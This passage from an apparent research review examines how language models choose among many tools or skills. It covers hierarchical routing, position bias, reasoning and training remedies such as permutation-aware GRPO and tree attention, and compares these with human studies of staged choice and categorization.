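These are large gains, but it isn't clear what the models did better. A model that finds the right group and then guesses among three synonyms should score 33%. GPT-4o-mini scored far above that and beat the stronger GPT-4o, so it must have somehow favored the skill Li had marked as correct. Seeing the three skills side by side may have made small differences in wording stand out. A model could also have reached the same score by preferring the plainest name, or a particular place in the group, if the correct skills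 tended to share that feature.

Li's categories were also unusually tidy, because the skills came from existing groups with distinct purposes. *AgentFlux* (2025) presents a system for running agents on a user's own device, in which the model likewise chooses a set of tools first and then a tool within it. The paper describes choosing the set as the easier step.

Wu and Lim (2026), in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, found the reverse when the decision model Jev chose a category first and then a tool within it. Jev always picked the right tool once it had the right category. Its errors came from choosing the category, because a tool can plausibly belong to more than one. Jev was already almost perfect on these tests when choosing from the full list, so a second stage could correct few errors and could introduce new ones. In a separate test where the added functions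 were clearly unrelated, Jev chose the right function 99.0% of the time from 2 options and 98.7% from 64.

Wu and Lim's first version of hierarchical routing had done worse because of faults in the setup. The model saw category names without descriptions, and some tools had no description either. Fixing these and another fault raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points. This is some evidence that clearer descriptions help, although the fixes were made together and the comparison was with a faulty system.

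Li recommends describing what is unique about each skill, for example by writing "compute rolling 7-day average" instead of "process data". Li didn't test this advice, but it follows from the finding that models had no trouble with 20 skills that did clearly different things. Better descriptions can't help with true duplicates, which a developer would do better to merge.

### Reasoning before choosing

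Lin and colleagues also tried four ways to make a model reason more. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In self-critique, it makes a choice, criticizes it and then chooses again. The other two methods were showing the model worked examples and having it compare options two at a time. Some of the methods raised accuracy, but with all four it still fell substantially as the list grew. Chain-of-thought did little to restore the correct option's lead or to reduce the preference for early options.

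These tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B, small models that predate much of the recent progress in reasoning. Newer evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from short lists. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the position of the needed document affected accuracy less in reasoning models than in other models. The paper attributes this to the extra reasoning, but reasoning models also differ from the others in their training.

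*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen for cognitive biases like those psychologists study in people. For the reasoning models among them, it varied the limit on reasoning from 0 to 8,192 tokens. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. The tests did not involve choosing from long lists, so they are stronger evidence against reasoning as a general remedy for bias than against its use in picking tools.

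Reasoning can even strengthen a preference for certain positions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured this preference in four small models on a scale where zero means none. With chain-of-thought, the score rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B and went from 0.31 to −1.14 in Qwen 3 8B, a stronger preference in the opposite direction. But the study was about the models' own preferences, such as their attitude to risk, and reasoning may help more when there is a correct answer.

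Even strong models can find the right answer when the options are in one order and miss it in another. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original machine learning study design and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the clearest position effects. When it chose correctly in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. Asking again in the other order should reveal the inconsistency, though it won't show which answer to trust.

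The kind of reasoning may matter more than the amount. *More Bias, Less Bias* (2025) had models write a case for every option before choosing, which made their answers less sensitive to the order of the options. Writing these cases is easy with four options, but with 160 it would take thousands of tokens.

*ToolBottleneckBench* is still the closest evidence on how recent reasoning models handle long lists. In the models that had most often been cut off before finishing their reasoning, the performance loss from 120 extra tools nearly disappeared once they could finish. A developer should therefore check whether a model is being cut off before adding more elaborate remedies.

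### Training a model to ignore the order

In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to give the same answer whatever order the options came in. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers a question several times and training favors the answers that score above the average. Normally, each ordering of a question's options has its own average, so a model can learn to do well when the options come in a convenient order without being penalized for failing in another.

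For a question with four options, the new method uses five orders: the four rotations of A, B, C and D, and the reverse of the original. The model answers each version several times. An answer scores 1 point if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. It gains another point if it matches the most common choice across all five versions, and loses a point if it doesn't. Length and formatting also affect the score slightly. Training then compares each answer's score with the average across all five versions.

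The table shows how consistent Llama 3.1 8B was before and after this training. With two options, consistency is how often the model made the same choice in both orders. With four, it is the share of the 24 possible orders in which the model made its most common choice.

| Test | Before, direct answer | Before, with reasoning | After, direct answer | After, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging two replies (MT-Bench) | 25% | 68% | 86% | 88% |
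| General knowledge, four options | 69% | 74% | 78% | 82% |
| Graduate-level science, four options | 40% | 54% | 54% | 57% |

Reasoning made the untrained model more consistent on all three tests. In the economic choices, reasoning had strengthened the same Llama model's position preference, which suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on the task. Training helped whether or not the model reasoned, but much of the gain came from reinforcement learning in general, since ordinary GRPO reached 81%, 78% and 56% on the same tests.

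Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested only two and four options. The method may still work with 160, but there are far too many possible orders to train on all of them. Consistency alone also doesn't make a choice right, since a model can always pick the same wrong tool.

*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) studied longer lists, testing ten decision models and comparing eight ways to reduce the effect of order. The OpenAI Decisions API's worst-case accuracy was 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options, but 44.2% with 151.

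However, the worst-case test became harder to pass as the list grew. A question counted only if the model answered it correctly in every order tested, and the number of orders tested equalled the number of options. A model with an independent 1% chance of error in each order would pass all 4 orders 96% of the time, but all 151 orders only 22% of the time. The drop in the worst-case score therefore shows how rarely a model is right in every order, but it exaggerates how much more sensitive to order the model becomes.

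The researchers tested each remedy on the same small model. Training on reshuffled options had little effect, perhaps partly because they had already spread the correct answers evenly over all positions in the training data, which left less bias toward particular positions to correct. Correcting the final probabilities for each position also did little, and averaging over many orders took too much computation on long lists.

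The best remedy was tree attention, in which the text of each option can draw on the question and on earlier words of the same option, but not on any other option. All the options are also assigned the same starting position, so their order can't affect the answer. The model still needs only one pass. A model trained this way matched the original's average accuracy, but adding tree attention to the original without retraining lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points.

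Tree attention prevents the descriptions from influencing one another, so if average accuracy doesn't suffer, these models seem to gain little from reading each option in light of the others. This may not hold for an agent that must choose between two similar tools, and the researchers didn't test tree attention in models that write text.

### The same remedies in people

Besedeš and colleagues tested two ways of choosing in stages on the 111 people who chose among 16 lotteries. In the tournament, people picked the best lottery from each of four groups of four, then chose among the four winners. In sequential elimination, they picked a favorite from four lotteries, then compared their current favorite with three new ones in each later round.

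| Procedure | Chose the best lottery | Winning chance given up | Seconds spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 at once | 23% | 14 points | 89 |
| Sequential elimination | 25% | 14 points | 124 |
| Tournament | 36% | 12 points | 142 |

The tournament raised the hit rate by more than half, but it raised the value of the chosen lottery by only the equivalent of 2 percentage points of winning chance, or about 50 cents on a $25 prize. Sequential elimination made no significant difference, because people tended to stay with their current favorite. Choosing a lottery in one round added as much to its appeal in the next as 10 more points of winning chance, so people were as likely to keep a favorite with a 70% chance of winning as to switch to a new lottery with an 80% chance.

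A language model might have a similar problem if it read a long list in batches and carried its top choice from each batch into the next, because Lin and colleagues' models held on to early options even within a single list. Partitioning avoids this by comparing winners only with other winners, as the tournament does for people.

The tournament doesn't seem to have helped just by giving people more chances to guess right. They picked the best of four lotteries 48% of the time in each of the two rounds. If their errors had been independent between rounds, they would have found the best of all 16 only 23% of the time (0.48 × 0.48), no more often than when they saw all 16 at once.

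Suppose instead that 31% of people could work out the best lottery and the rest guessed. People would then choose the best lottery 48% of the time in each round and 35% of the time over the whole tournament, close to the actual figures. They would also choose it 35% of the time with all 16 lotteries shown at once, but the actual figure was only 23%. So some people who could find the best of four apparently didn't try to work out the best of 16, which fits the shorter time they spent. This looks like real overload, caused by people saving effort.

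A model given 160 options in one prompt still processes all of them, so splitting them into groups probably helps it for a different reason than it helps people. Smaller groups may, for example, reduce the effect of its preference for early options. But for both models and people, one mistake in an early round can eliminate the best option.

People didn't like the tournament either. Half of them ranked it last, and more than half preferred to see everything at once. Of the 30 people who did best in the tournament, 73% preferred the single list. A developer who splits a list for a model doesn't have to worry about such preferences.

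Sorting options into categories can make people more satisfied with their choice, which has even less to do with choosing well. Mogilner, Rudnick and Iyengar (2008), in *The Mere Categorization Effect*, had 61 students choose from a rack of the same magazines, arranged the same way, under either 3 or 18 headings. Students who had to pick a magazine they didn't normally read rated their choice at 7.5 out of 10 with 18 headings and 6.2 with 3. Those picking a familiar magazine were about equally satisfied either way.

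The researchers then offered people a menu of 50 coffees. Some menus had no categories, some had informative ones such as "Nutty", and others had categories named after invented coffee shops or labelled with letters ("Category A", "Category B" and so on). Everyone received the same coffee, whatever they ordered. People who knew little about coffee rated it 3.5 out of 7 when the menu had no categories, 4.5 with informative categories and 4.9 with lettered ones.

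Categories labelled only with letters can't have helped anyone find a better coffee, but Mogilner and colleagues found that categories made the menu seem more varied, which gave people a stronger sense of having made their own choice. Li's categories were meant to help a model pick the right skill, and Li measured only whether it did. Labelling some of the tools in a prompt "Category A" would give the model no new information about them, and it would still have to choose from the whole list.
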